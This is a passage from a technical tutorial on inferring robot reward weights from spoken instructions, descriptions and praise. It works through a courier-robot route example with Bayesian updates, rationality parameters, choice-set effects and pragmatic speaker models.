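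In a navigation task that needed all three operations, FLEX scored 0.99, compared with 0.69 for the add-only method of Peng and colleagues and 0.78 for a single prompt that asked for the whole new list at once. The single prompt was also inconsistent, scoring 0.99 on a task that needed two operations but only 0.64 on the simplest task, which needed one new feature. Asking the model several narrow questions gave more dependable results. But because FLEX relies on the model's common sense, it handles widely shared preferences better than personal or surprising ones.

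Other systems have a language model write the entire reward function. According to *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026), Eureka used GPT-4 to write reward programs, improved them over many training runs, and matched human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks. Later systems added checks that take less computation than training runs. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) describes unit tests that confirm the code runs and returns the right type of output. *PROF* (2025) generates several programs at once so that at least one will run, then ranks and refines them. In *Towards Autonomous Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Robotic Manipulation with Large Language Models* (2025), the model must also define success and failure, which makes a vague task description more precise.

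These systems begin with a description of a task, such as spinning a pen, and an observer can see whether the robot succeeded. An observer can't check a personal preference this way. A program written from "I like a peaceful route" may run without errors but count trees when the customer meant something else, and only the customer's reactions will reveal the mistake. It helps that engineers can inspect the code, which is partly why *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to search for reward programs that explain expert demonstrations. But a reward program can only use what the system measures, and *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025) notes that reward code needs a symbolic description of the environment. For example, code that computes the distance to a cone works only if another part of the system reports the cone's position.

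### When the feature is not on the list

Suppose a customer tells the courier robot, "Avoid the cobbles, the box is full of glasses." The robot's only features are quiet and short, and the quiet route, route A, happens to be cobbled. A language model that has to choose one feature will probably choose quiet, because a cart rattles on cobbles, and this would favor the route the customer wants to avoid.

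We can calculate the damage with the Gaussian update from the previous section. The weight on quiet starts at 0 with a variance of 25, the noise variance is still ½, and the remark is scored as +15 for quiet. The update raises the weight to 14.7 and lowers its variance to 0.49, so the robot takes route A and rattles over the cobbles. The customer then says "That was terrible", which is scored as −15. Quiet is the only feature that route A has, so the criticism returns the same weight to 0, with a variance of 0.25.

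The estimate has returned to its starting value, but its variance is a hundredth of the original. The robot is now almost certain that the customer does not care about noise, although neither remark was about noise. If the customer later says "Quiet streets are good", also scored at +15, the weight will rise to only 5.0, instead of the 14.7 it would have reached without the two misread remarks. If the robot had also had a feature for smooth streets, with a value of 1 for routes B and C, the first remark would have raised that feature's weight and kept the robot off the cobbles.

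Abi Nader and colleagues tested their system on 15 people who were not experts. Some said things like "move to the right lane", but no feature recorded which lane the car was in. The closest feature rewards staying centred in a lane, so raising its weight would discourage the lane change they asked for. The system reduces this risk by relying more on the steering correction when the language model's confidence in its interpretation is low.

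The simplest safeguard is to let the language model answer "none of these". Before FLEX adds a feature, it asks the model whether the existing list already captures the correction. The model's answer may be wrong, so it is worth checking against the person's behaviour. If a customer keeps choosing one of two routes that have identical feature values, no set of weights can explain the choice, so a feature must be missing. Remarks that differ sharply from the predicted sentiment can also indicate a missing feature. In the cobbles example, the second remark was predicted to score 14.7, give or take 1, but it scored −15. Repeated mismatches like this on the same route suggest that the robot isn't measuring something about it.

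A robot can also put what it has learned into words. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) does this so people can correct preferences that their demonstrations taught poorly. The paper assumes the robot already has all the features it needs, but the same step could help expose a missing one. If the courier robot had replied, "I'll take quieter streets, then", the customer could have corrected it before it set off with the glasses.

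### "A bit slower"

A customer's request to a robot, "Could you go a bit slower?", specifies the feature (speed) and the direction of the change, but not its size. The robot also has to translate the change in speed into a change in a reward weight. Suppose its reward for travelling at speed *v* is av − bv², where *a* is the value of arriving sooner and *b* is how much the customer dislikes speed. The best speed is a/(2b), so the robot has to raise *b* by 11% to go 10% slower, and double *b* to halve its speed. A designer can decide how much slower "a bit slower" is and solve for the weight, which is safer than asking a language model to guess the weight.

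This works less well when the robot has only a few options. If the weight on quiet is 0.9 and the weight on short is 1, the robot takes route B. Raising the weight on quiet by 0.05 doesn't change the route, but raising it by 0.15 makes the robot take route A. No weight will make it take a route only slightly quieter than B, because there isn't one.

Current systems mostly avoid inferring degree from language. FLEX ignores how much further "Stay even further away from the laptop" implies and relies on demonstrations to determine the amount. Hwang and colleagues' simulated people have weights of only −1, 0 or +1, so their results do not show whether the method can tell a mild preference from a strong one. Sethuraman and colleagues set weights by hand at three levels, which is also too coarse to test "a bit".

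Abi Nader and colleagues ask a language model for the size of each weight change, between 0 and 6. They then cap the change at five times the amount by which the driver's correction altered the feature. The cap prevents large jumps, but if a driver says "a bit slower" while making a correction that leaves the speed feature unchanged, the words will not change the speed weight. The 0-to-6 range also contains no negative numbers, so a model that keeps to it cannot lower a weight when the driver says "don't worry about the puddles", even though another line of the prompt asks for a direction.

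The same request can also have a larger effect in one place than in another. When Sethuraman and colleagues told their robot to keep as far from people as possible, its average distance grew from 1.01 to 1.25 metres in an office and from 1.42 to 2.01 metres in a home. A system that has learned what weight produces "a bit further away" in one room should check the resulting path when it moves to another.

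### "The obstacle"

Some words don't refer to a fixed feature. In Abi Nader and colleagues' busiest driving scene, "the obstacle" could be a cone, a puddle or another car. Their language model can usually identify which one from the steering correction, and when the researchers withheld that information, the error rose considerably. The scene also helps with mistakes in speech. When one participant said "coin" instead of "cone", the system interpreted the word correctly because there was a cone on the road and no coin.

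Hwang and colleagues clarified vague instructions by comparing two paths. They gave GPT-5 an instruction such as "Stay close" or just "Table", along with a person's demonstration and the shortest path between the same two points. They then asked it to complete the instruction so that it explained the difference between the paths. Its answers included the right instruction 76% of the time. Of the numbers marked as relevant, 47% were actually irrelevant, and using the completed instructions cut this to about 30%.

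All this depends on the robot recognising what is in front of it. On 70 photographs of indoor scenes, Sethuraman and colleagues' vision model identified the type of room 98.6% of the time but recognised only 53.6% of the objects. If the vision model misses a glass bottle, the language model has nothing to connect "the fragile thing" to. The researchers warn that if the vision model detects a person who is not there, the weights will change for no reason. Newer vision models probably recognise more, but a team should test the vision model separately, because its errors look like misunderstood sentences.

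The system must also decide which other situations a remark applies to. Sethuraman and colleagues store each rule with the type of room, the lighting, the objects nearby and whether people are present, so a request to slow down in dim light has no effect in daylight. If the courier stored the time of day in the same way, it could learn that a customer wants quiet streets only at night. FLEX instead broadens remarks, extending one about a laptop to phones and other electronics. If it extends the remark too little, the owner has to repeat it for every device, and if it extends it too far, the robot takes detours around things the owner doesn't mind. FLEX's lowest score across the seven navigation tasks was 0.91, on the one that required only this kind of broadening.

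## Scoring instructions and descriptions against possible rewards

Once the courier robot has linked "route A" to an option with features (1, 0), and "quiet streets" to the quiet feature, it needs a likelihood, which is the probability that a customer with each of the nine possible rewards would say each sentence. The regression from the collecting game treats every message as a noisy measurement of some weights. This works tolerably for praise, but an instruction is easier to understand as a choice, because the customer named one route when they could have named another.

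### Instructions as noisy choices

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed one formula for many kinds of evidence, from demonstrations to switching a robot off. It needs two ingredients. The first is the set of options *C* that the person could have chosen from. The second is a grounding function ψ, which converts each option into robot behaviour, because a reward function gives a value to a route but not to a sentence. The probability that a person with weights *w* picks option *c* is then

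P(c | w) = exp(β R(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β R(ψ(c′)))

with the sum running over every option *c′* in the set. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At zero they choose at random, and as β grows they almost always choose the best. For any β in between, people make cheap mistakes more often than expensive ones.

Suppose β is 1 and the customer can ask for any of the three routes. A customer with weights (+1, −1), who likes quiet and dislikes short routes, values A at 1, B at −1 and C at 0. The exponentials are 2.72, 0.37 and 1, so this customer says "Take route A" with probability 2.72 / 4.09 = 0.67. A customer with weights (0, +1) values only B, and asks for A with probability 1 / 4.72 = 0.21. Repeating this calculation for all nine pairs of weights, then applying Bayes' rule with a prior of 1/9 each, gives the third column below. The last column is for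 the description, read strictly.

| Weights (quiet, short) | Likelihood of "Take route A" | Posterior after "Take route A" | Posterior after "Quiet streets are good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (+1, −1) | 0.67 | 0.215 | 1/3 |
| (+1, 0) | 0.58 | 0.187 | 1/3 |
| (+1, +1) | 0.42 | 0.137 | 1/3 |
| (0, −1) | 0.42 | 0.137 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | 0.33 | 0.108 | 0 |
| (0, +1) | 0.21 | 0.069 | 0 |
| (−1, −1) | 0.21 | 0.069 | 0 |
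| (−1, 0) | 0.16 | 0.050 | 0 |
| (−1, +1) | 0.09 | 0.029 | 0 |

The instruction raises the probability that quiet has weight +1 from 0.33 to 0.54 (the sum of the first three rows). It also raises the probability that short has weight −1 from 0.33 to 0.42, although the customer never mentioned length. This is because a customer who valued short routes would have been more likely to ask for route B, the short one.

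This inference affects what the robot does tomorrow, when roadworks close route A. The average weight on short is now −0.19, so a robot that acts on the averages will take C, the noisy long route, instead of B, the noisy short one. That would baffle a customer who had only wanted quiet for one delivery. Because the average is close to zero and the weight could still easily be +1, the robot should ask the customer if it can.

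The robot would have learned the same thing from watching the customer walk route A. For a demonstration, Jeon and colleagues take the options to be all the behaviours the person could have performed, and the grounding maps each behaviour to itself. For language, the options are the sentences the person could have said. If each route has exactly one sentence that names it, the two sets of options match one to one, so every term in the formula is the same and so is the posterior. Demonstrations and language may still need different values of β, since saying "route A" is easier than steering a robot along it.

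Many instructions fit more than one behaviour, and Jeon and colleagues score such an instruction by the average reward of all the behaviours it allows. "Take a long route" allows A and C, whose average reward is half the weight on quiet. If the customer's only alternative was to say "Take a short route", the probability that short has weight −1 rises to 0.48. The probability that quiet has weight +1 also rises, from 0.33 to 0.40, but only because one of the two long routes happens to be quiet. Other instructions name a single step, such as "Turn left here". The reward of one step depends on where it leads, so Jeon and colleagues suggest scoring it by its Q-value, which is the reward of the step plus the reward the person can expect afterwards.

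A robot can also obey an instruction without learning anything from it. In the mushroom study, Sumers and colleagues define a literal listener, which uses only the conventional meaning of the words. It treats an instruction as a partial policy, a rule for what to do in some situations. If the mushroom it was told to pick is there, it picks that one, and otherwise it picks at random. A courier that worked this way would take route A today and choose at random between B and C tomorrow, and it would still give each of the nine possible rewards a probability of 1/9.

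That is often enough for closely supervised work, and it keeps the robot from overruling a clear request because of something it inferred earlier. The two treatments are compatible. A sensible courier takes route A today because the customer asked for it, and also uses the request to update its reward weights for days when it has no instruction.

### Descriptions as statements about the weights

"Quiet streets are good" names no route, so there is no behaviour to put into the formula. The simplest approach is to check whether the sentence is true under each reward function. The strict likelihood is 1 if the customer's weight on quiet is positive and 0 otherwise. This removes six of the nine reward functions and leaves three with a probability of 1/3 each. The weight on short is still equally likely to be −1, 0 or +1, so if route A closes tomorrow, this robot has no preference between B and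 C and can detect this.

Sumers and colleagues used the strict version for descriptions that gave one feature and its value, such as "blue, −2". There were six features with five possible values each, so a full grid would contain 15,625 reward functions, and one description would leave 3,125. The description leaves the estimates of the other five weights unchanged only because the researchers assumed that the weights were unrelated. If a courier company knows that customers who like quiet streets are usually in no hurry, its prior will connect the weights for noise and route length, and a remark about noise will also change the estimate for length.

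A likelihood based on truth assumes that people say true things, and the mushroom study gives some support for this. A speaker who cared only about results would sometimes exaggerate, calling a spotted mushroom +2 instead of +1 to make sure the listener picked it. The participants regularly chose the true value, even when exaggerating would have worked better. But they knew the exact values and selected them from a menu, so they had fewer chances to make a mistake than a customer typing on a phone.

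The values 1 and 0 are not the actual probabilities that a customer will say this sentence, since one who likes quiet could say many other true things. The strict version assumes that every customer for whom the sentence is true is equally likely to say it, so it infers nothing from the fact that this customer didn't mention length.

Its practical weakness is that once a reward function has a probability of zero, no later evidence can raise it, because Bayes' rule multiplies. If the customer later says "Quiet streets are bad", or seems to because one word was misheard, no candidate fits both remarks and the denominator of Bayes' rule is zero.

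The usual fix is to assume an error rate, for example by setting the likelihood to 0.9 where the sentence is true and 0.1 where it is false. "Quiet streets are good" then gives a probability of 0.82 that quiet has weight +1. If the customer then says the opposite, the probabilities for −1, 0 and +1 become 0.47, 0.05 and 0.47. The robot concludes that the customer has strong feelings about noise and that one of the two remarks was a mistake, even if the customer wants quiet only at night.

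The error rate should include the robot's mistakes as well as the speaker's. This matters most when a customer repeats a remark. Hearing "Quiet streets are good" twice raises the probability from 0.82 to 0.98 if errors are independent between the two remarks. But if the robot links the customer's words to the wrong feature, it will probably do so both times, so the second remark should raise the probability much less.

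Gaussian noise can also soften the likelihood, as in the collecting-game regression. If the system scores the sentence at +1 with a standard deviation of ½, a customer who is indifferent to quiet is still possible, but one who hates it is almost ruled out.

| Likelihood for "Quiet streets are good" | Quiet −1 | Quiet 0 | Quiet +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Error rate of 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.82 |
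| Gaussian, standard deviation ½ | 0.0003 | 0.12 | 0.88 |

The Gaussian version suits remarks that express a degree, such as "I can't stand noise", but works less well for a plain "good". If the grid ran up to +3, scoring "good" as +1 would make a weight of +3 exactly as improbable as −1, although someone who adores quiet streets would also agree that they are good. For such words, keeping a threshold at zero and adding an error rate is safer.

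Abi Nader and colleagues also treat a remark as a noisy observation, but of how far the weights should move from the robot's current estimate. This is a natural reading of "Stay far from the cones!", because the driver is reacting to what the car is doing now. It is less natural for general statements. A customer who says "Quiet streets are good" to a robot that already favours them is probably confirming the estimate, but a system that interpreted the remark as a request for change would raise the weight each time the customer repeated it.

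A designer can also get the likelihood from a language model. In *Language and Experience*, a 2025 paper on social learning, the candidates are small programs that describe the rules and rewards of a game. The system describes each candidate to a language model, prompts it for advice to a future player, and calculates the probability that the model would reply with the message the system actually received. For the courier, that would take nine prompts, one for each kind of customer. The paper acknowledges that a language model is not an accurate model of human speakers, but only relative likelihoods matter. If the model underestimates the probability of a customer's phrasing by a factor of a thousand under all nine rewards, the error cancels. Errors won't cancel if the model associates certain phrasings with certain kinds of customer when no such association exists among real customers, so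 the scores still need checking against real remarks.

### Comparative remarks and praise

"Slower than that" describes a change to something the robot has just done. Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024), in *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, score such a remark as a preference for an imagined movement over the one the person saw. They first train a network to represent movements and remarks in the same space, using pairs of movements with a sentence describing the difference. "Move faster" then becomes a direction in that space, whether or not anyone wants the robot to move faster. When a person makes a remark, the system adds this direction to the movement they saw and applies the noisy-choice formula to the two:

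P(improved preferred to original) = exp(R(improved)) / (exp(R(improved)) + exp(R(original)))

If the courier has just taken route B, with features (0, 1), and the customer says "quieter than that", the imagined route is (1, 1), which need not exist. The rewards of the two routes differ only by the weight on quiet, so the probability that this weight is +1 rises to 0.49 and the robot learns nothing about length. If the robot had instead taken the remark as a request for route A, the nearest real alternative, it would also have concluded that the customer dislikes short routes.

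Yang and colleagues add a second term. Because the person chose this improvement over any other, the imagined result should also score higher than the results of other remarks. In the example, a customer who asks for "quieter" instead of "longer" should gain more from quiet than from extra length. In simulation, the two terms together worked better than either alone. Ten people then used the method to teach a real robot arm to pick up a spoon without passing over a pan. On average, they scored it 23.9% higher than a system that learned from choices between two movements. They also took 11.3% less time per answer, including the typing. Ten people is a small sample, and their ratings of the learned behaviour dipped between the fifth and tenth remarks.

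"Slower than that" means that the person's ideal speed is lower than the one they saw. A linear reward can't represent this, because a negative weight on speed makes slower always better, and the best robot then barely moves. Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*, build the ideal into the likelihood. For each candidate reward they take the movement that would be ideal under it, and a remark is more probable the more closely it points from the movement shown towards that ideal. The same person would then say "faster" to a robot that crawled. The researchers use this likelihood mainly to choose which movement to show next. When they also took the final weights from it, the results fluctuated and were worse than those of a neural network trained with Yang and colleagues' two terms.

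Comparative remarks can also explain a choice. A choice alone doesn't show why the person made it, so the method in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) also collects the person's reasons. For example, "The first one, because it's quieter" gives both a choice between routes and a statement about one feature, noise.

Praise also fits the noisy-choice formula. Jeon and colleagues point to studies in which people rewarded and punished a learner according to how well it did relative to their expectations. They therefore treat "Good job" as a preference for what the robot did over what the person expected it to do. If the courier took route B and the customer had expected C, "Good job" is evidence only that short routes are good. If the customer had expected A, it is also evidence against quiet routes. This approach allows for praise of an attempt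 that is only decent, but the robot has to guess what the customer expected.

### Setting β and the noise level

In the courier example, β = 1 describes a rather unreliable customer. Someone who wants only quiet would ask for route A just 58% of the time. With β = 3 they would do so 91% of the time, and the posterior probabilities after "Take route A" would be 0.71 for quiet at +1 and 0.45 for short at −1. If the customer never made a mistake and broke ties at random, these probabilities would be 0.75 and 0.45.

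Jeon and colleagues relate β to how far people's choices fall short of the best option on average. If the designer assumes nothing else about how people choose, the noisy-choice formula follows, with a smaller β for a larger shortfall. For the customer who wants only quiet, the average shortfall is 0.42 with β = 1 and 0.09 with β = 3, on a scale where the right route is worth 1. A designer may find it easier to estimate this shortfall than to pick β directly.

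The value of β also depends on the units of the reward. The formula contains only the product of β and the reward, so doubling every weight and halving β gives the same result. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) deals with this by estimating the product first and then β separately. If a team fixes its weights at −1, 0 and +1 and then switches a distance feature from kilometres to metres, it inadvertently multiplies the differences in distance by a thousand, and its model will treat a slightly careless customer as infallible about distance.

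Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, tested whether it is worth measuring β, which many earlier systems had left at 1. They gave people and simulated people a known reward, collected feedback on it, and chose the β that made this feedback most probable. Four known rewards, with five pieces of feedback on each, were enough to fit β. In simulated navigation tasks, the fitted value did nearly as well as the true one, and much better than the default when the feedback was poor. It also helped when the simulated person had a systematic bias that the formula does not describe. The procedure carries over to sentences, but the exact results may not, because the feedback consisted of demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops. A courier company could tell testers "you like quiet and don't care about length", record what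 they ask for, and fit β to their instructions and an error rate to their descriptions.

Ghosal and colleagues advise guessing low when the right value of β is uncertain, and the courier example shows why. Suppose a customer who cares only about short routes says "Take route A" by mistake. The probability of their true weights, (0, +1), falls from 0.11 to 0.07 with β = 1, to 0.014 with β = 3, and to about one in 73,000 with β = 10. It would then take several correct requests to reverse the effect of one mistake. Guessing too low does less harm. If a customer who cares only about quiet correctly asks for route A, the probability of their true weights reaches 0.19 with β = 1 instead of 0.28 with β = 3, and the next few requests will close that gap.

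Ghosal and colleagues recommend a separate β for each type of feedback. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes varying β for each piece of feedback according to how reliable it is likely to be. That paper is about choices between language model outputs, but the idea also suits speech well. For example, a route shouted from a moving car deserves a lower β than one typed at leisure. For their model of how people choose between instructions and descriptions, Sumers and colleagues tried values from 1 to 10 and found that 3 worked best. Their weights ran from −2 to 2 and their speakers used menus, so 3, like 1, is not a universal value.

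### Which alternatives the speaker had in mind

The other input to the formula is the set of options, which designers often choose without much thought. The four cases below use the same instruction, "Take route A", and the same β of 1, but different assumptions about what else the customer could have asked for. Route D is a new path that is both quiet and short.

| Routes the robot assumes the customer considered | Quiet is +1 | Short is −1 |
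|---|---|---|
| A and C | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| A and B | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| A, B and C | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| A, B, C and D | 0.49 | 0.49 |

With only A and C in the set, the instruction gives no evidence about length, because both routes are long. In the original example, all the evidence about length came from the assumption that the customer had considered route B and rejected it.

The last row is the most worrying because a more accurate map makes the robot worse at inferring what its customer wants. Suppose path D opened this morning and the customer hasn't heard of it. They like quiet and short routes equally, and ask for A out of habit. The robot's map includes D, so it infers that the customer dislikes short routes. With β = 3, the probability of the customer's true weights, (+1, +1), is 0.15 if the robot leaves D out of the set and 0.02 if it includes it.

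Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give a supermarket example of the same mistake. A shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because they did not notice the cheaper, larger one beside it, and a robot that saw both infers that the shopper likes paying more for fewer peanuts. In their simulations of a robot crossing a grid with lava, a wrong set of options usually made no difference to the robot's behaviour. But some cases were very bad, especially when the person and the robot each had options the other lacked and only the robot knew about the best one. In the extreme case, the person's choice is the worst of the robot's options under the person's true reward, and the robot learns the opposite of what they want. These simulations used demonstrations, but an instruction that names one action has the same likelihood and so the same weakness.

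The probabilities also depend on how many similar options are listed. If the route planner lists ten nearly identical versions of route B, the formula treats the customer as having turned down ten short routes, and the probability that short has weight −1 rises from 0.42 to 0.58. Freedman and colleagues mention earlier models that account for people's indifference between similar options. A simpler fix is to merge near-duplicates before scoring.

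The best protection is to know the set instead of guessing it. If the app shows the customer three routes and asks them to pick one, the robot can use those three as the set. When the customer speaks freely, the set should contain routes they are likely to know, which a company can estimate from past orders. The robot can at least detect a request for something outside the set, such as "Take the canal path" when the map has no canal path, and Freedman and colleagues recommend falling back on a safe default in that case.

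Strict descriptions avoid this problem. Whether "Quiet streets are good" is true of a customer does not depend on which routes exist or which ones the customer knows about. A strict description can still be misinterpreted if its words are linked to the wrong feature.

### Why descriptions seldom settle trade-offs

Descriptions are less useful when two good things conflict. Suppose the customer says "Quiet streets are good" and then "Short routes are good". Under a strict reading, only the weights (+1, +1) fit both remarks, and these weights make A and B equally good. The remarks establish the sign of both weights, but the robot still can't choose between the quiet route and the short one.

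The reason is clearer on a finer grid, where each weight can be 1, 2 or 3. Both remarks are true of all nine combinations. Quiet matters more than length in three of them, less in three, and equally in three, and more remarks of the same kind would not change these counts. But a single instruction, "Take route A", scored with β = 1, raises the probability that quiet matters more from 0.33 to 0.53 and lowers the probability that length matters more from 0.33 to 0.15.

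Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, use a limiting case that explains the difference. As β grows, each choice turns into an inequality that requires the weights to make the chosen option at least as good as the rejected one. Choosing A over B requires w(quiet) ≥ w(short), which compares the two weights. "Quiet streets are good" requires w(quiet) > 0, which compares one weight with zero.

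Some descriptions address the trade-off. "Quiet matters more to me than speed" has the same effect as a perfectly reliable choice of A over B, apart from ties. The mushroom descriptions give more information because they put a number on each feature, and two numbers on the same scale determine how much one feature is worth relative to the other. People rarely talk like this outside an experiment. A customer who calls quiet streets "great" and short routes "good" may or may not mean that quiet streets are worth more, and hasn't said how much more.

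Choices between real routes can narrow down the rate. Suppose a customer asks for a quiet route that takes eight minutes longer, and on another day turns down one that takes fifteen minutes longer. If they made both choices carefully, quiet is worth between eight and fifteen minutes to them. The customer could have told the robot the lower limit in one sentence, "I'd go eight minutes out of my way for some peace". Few people know their own rate well enough to volunteer it, but they may be able to answer if the robot asks about a particular detour.

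## Inferring a reward from why the speaker chose those words

Taken literally, "Quiet streets are good" gives the courier robot no evidence about route length. A human listener would probably guess that length matters less to this customer, since someone who cared about both could have mentioned both. Linguists call such inferences pragmatic. To make one, a listener needs a speaker model, an assumption about how a person with a given reward chooses what to say.

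### "Some of the cookies"

The best-known mathematical account is the Rational Speech Acts framework, which Frank and Goodman introduced in 2012. In the mushroom study, Sumers and colleagues explain it with a woman called Alice, who announces "I ate some of the cookies". The sentence is literally true even if she ate all of them, but a typical listener, Bob, concludes that she left a few. The framework gets to this conclusion in three steps:

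- Literal listener: L₀(w | u) ∝ P(w) if *u* is true of *w*, and 0 otherwise
- Speaker: S₁(u | w) ∝ exp(β ln L₀(w | u))
- Pragmatic listener: L₁(w | u) ∝ S₁(u | w) P(w)

Here *w* is the state of the world, and ∝ means the results still have to be rescaled to add up to one. The second line is the noisy-choice formula again, with a route's reward replaced by a measure of how strongly the literal listener would believe the truth after hearing *u*.

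Suppose there are three cookies, and Bob thinks Alice is equally likely to have eaten none, one, two or three. "Some" is true of one, two and three, so a literal listener who hears it gives each a probability of 1/3. "All" is true only of three. If Alice ate all three, "all" would make a literal listener certain of that, while "some" would leave the probability at 1/3. With β = 1 she therefore says "all" three times out of four. If she ate one or two, "some" is her only true option. When Bob hears "some", he gives one, two and three cookies relative weights of 1, 1 and ¼, so the probability that she ate them all falls from the literal listener's 1/3 to 1/9. With β = 3 it falls to 1/57.

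Bob's conclusion depends on how accurate his model of Alice is. If she finished the plate but says "some" because she is embarrassed, Bob will confidently and wrongly conclude that she left some food.

### What a customer leaves out

The same steps work when *w* is a list of reward weights. Suppose the courier's customer can say that quiet streets are good or bad, or that short routes are good or bad. The customer makes one true statement, chosen with equal probability from the true options, and never mentions a feature that doesn't matter to them.

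A customer with weights (+1, 0) has only one true statement available, so they say "Quiet streets are good" with probability 1. Customers with (+1, +1) or (+1, −1) have two true statements available and choose this one half the time. The other six kinds of customer never say it. Dividing 1, ½ and ½ by their sum gives posterior probabilities of ½, ¼ and ¼. The probability that length does not matter rises from 1/3 to 1/2, although the customer never mentioned length.

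This doesn't help the robot choose between routes B and C when route A closes, because the average weight on "short" is still zero. But it does reduce how much the robot can expect to lose by guessing. Learning the true weight before choosing would gain the robot 1/3 of a point on average under the strict reading, but only 1/4 after allowing for the customer's silence. The rule of thumb in the collecting game lowered the weight of every unmentioned feature, whereas this calculation moves the estimate towards zero from both sides.

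The inference weakens as the number of features grows. With five features instead of two, the same customer's silence about length raises the probability that length does not matter to only 0.41, because the customer had more things to choose from. The inference also assumes that customers don't mention features they don't care about. If they were just as likely to say "I don't care how long it takes" as to state a preference, every customer who likes quiet would have two true things to say in the two-feature case, and silence about length would be no evidence of whether it matters.

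People also leave out things that seem too obvious to mention. *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025), a paper on household robots, gives the example of "Prepare food", a request that doesn't specify which food to use or whether to wash it. Its system fills the gaps from the person's past behavior, for instance by inferring that they like fruit washed before eating. A courier's customer may likewise assume that everyone wants a parcel soon. The table shows how much the posterior after "Quiet streets are good" depends on such assumptions.

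| What the robot assumes about customers who like quiet | Short is −1 | Short is 0 | Short is +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All are equally likely to say it (strict reading) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| They pick evenly among true statements | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| The same, but nobody bothers to say that short is good | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| They mention everything that matters to them | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Under the third assumption, the robot would take the short route B tomorrow. Under the last one, it would be certain that length doesn't matter and would never ask about it.

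A company can measure this with the same kind of test it uses to fit β, by counting how often testers leave out a preference they hold. If testers with a preference about length failed to mention it 80% of the time, and indifferent testers never mentioned it, silence about length would raise the probability of indifference only from 0.33 to 0.38.

### Speaking to change what the listener does

Customers usually talk to a courier because they want their parcels delivered well, not because they want it to hold accurate beliefs. Sumers and colleagues therefore gave the speaker in their 2022 model a different aim, which is to maximise the reward that the listener's actions will earn:

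U(u) = (1/H) × present reward + (1 − 1/H) × future reward

The present reward is what the listener can expect from its next choice after hearing *u*. The future reward is the average expected reward over all the situations it might face later. The horizon, *H*, is the number of decisions the listener will make based on one utterance. With *H* = 1, only the present reward counts, while with *H* = 4, the future reward gets three quarters of the weight.

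In the mushroom world, green is worth +2, red 0 and blue −2, while spotted adds 1, solid adds 0 and striped subtracts 1. The three colors and three textures make nine kinds of mushroom, and each patch contains three different kinds, so there are 84 possible patches. After hearing a description, the literal listener computes each mushroom's average value under the rewards consistent with it, then chooses with a β of 3.

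We can score some messages by hand for a patch containing a spotted green mushroom (worth 3), a solid green one (2) and a solid blue one (−2).

| Message | Present reward | Future reward | Utility, H = 1 | Utility, H = 2 | Utility, H = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Take the spotted green one" | 3.00 | 0.75 | 3.00 | 1.88 | 1.31 |
| "Green is +2" | 2.49 | 1.28 | 2.49 | 1.89 | 1.58 |
| "Spotted is +1" | 2.73 | 0.56 | 2.73 | 1.65 | 1.10 |
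| "Spotted is +2" (false) | 2.99 | 0.64 | 2.99 | 1.81 | 1.23 |

The instruction is the best message for this patch because it picks out the best mushroom exactly. But only one patch in three contains a spotted green mushroom, and in the others the listener chooses at random, so the future reward is only 0.75. No other instruction does better. The description "Green is +2" doesn't distinguish between the two green mushrooms here, which lowers the reward by about half a point, but it helps in any patch that has both green and other colours. By H = 2 the two messages are almost equally good, and by H = 4 the description is clearly better.

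Sumers and colleagues found the same pattern across all 84 patches. With a horizon of H = 1, a speaker limited to instructions earned the highest possible average, 1.75. As the horizon grew, descriptions did better than instructions, and a nearly perfect speaker with access to both ended up using only descriptions. Instructions do better in larger patches, because a single feature is less likely to identify the best mushroom.

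### Inferring the horizon along with the reward

A listener can run this model backwards. It scores each candidate reward by how likely a speaker with that reward would have been to choose the message. Since it seldom knows how far ahead the speaker was thinking, it also adds up the possibilities for *H*:

L₁(w | s, u) ∝ Σ S₁(u | w, s, H) P(H) P(w)

The sum runs over the horizons, and *s* is the set of options in view, such as the three mushrooms in the patch.

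The type of message is evidence about the horizon. Suppose the listener already knows the weights, and a speaker with β = 3 chooses between the first two messages in the table. The speaker gives the instruction with probability 0.82 if H = 1, 0.49 if H = 2 and 0.31 if H = 4. If all three horizons are equally likely beforehand, the instruction raises the probability of H = 1 to 0.51. The description lowers it to 0.13 and raises the probability of H = 4 to 0.50. The full model does this calculation for every candidate list of weights at once.

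The speaker's horizon determines how far to generalise from a message. A speaker with H = 1 was only comparing the options in view, so the message gives little evidence about features that none of those options had. It is stronger evidence about the weights if the speaker had a long horizon, because they chose it to be useful in many situations. If a customer tells the courier "Take route A" when they could as easily have typed "Quiet streets are good", this suggests that the customer was thinking only about this parcel.

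Inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, applies similar reasoning to reward functions that engineers write as numbers. Because engineers choose those numbers with particular test situations in mind, the method treats the numbers as evidence about the true reward, not as the reward itself, and leaves the reward uncertain in situations the engineers did not consider. If an engineer tested the courier robot only on paved streets and gave mud no weight, the robot should not conclude that mud is harmless.

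Sumers and colleagues point out that their pragmatic listener treats a sentence in the same way, as something that served the speaker's purpose at the time and stands in for the full reward. Language has two advantages over numbers here. People who are not engineers can use it, and they can talk about things that are not present, such as a poisonous mushroom the listener has never come across.

### The mushroom experiment

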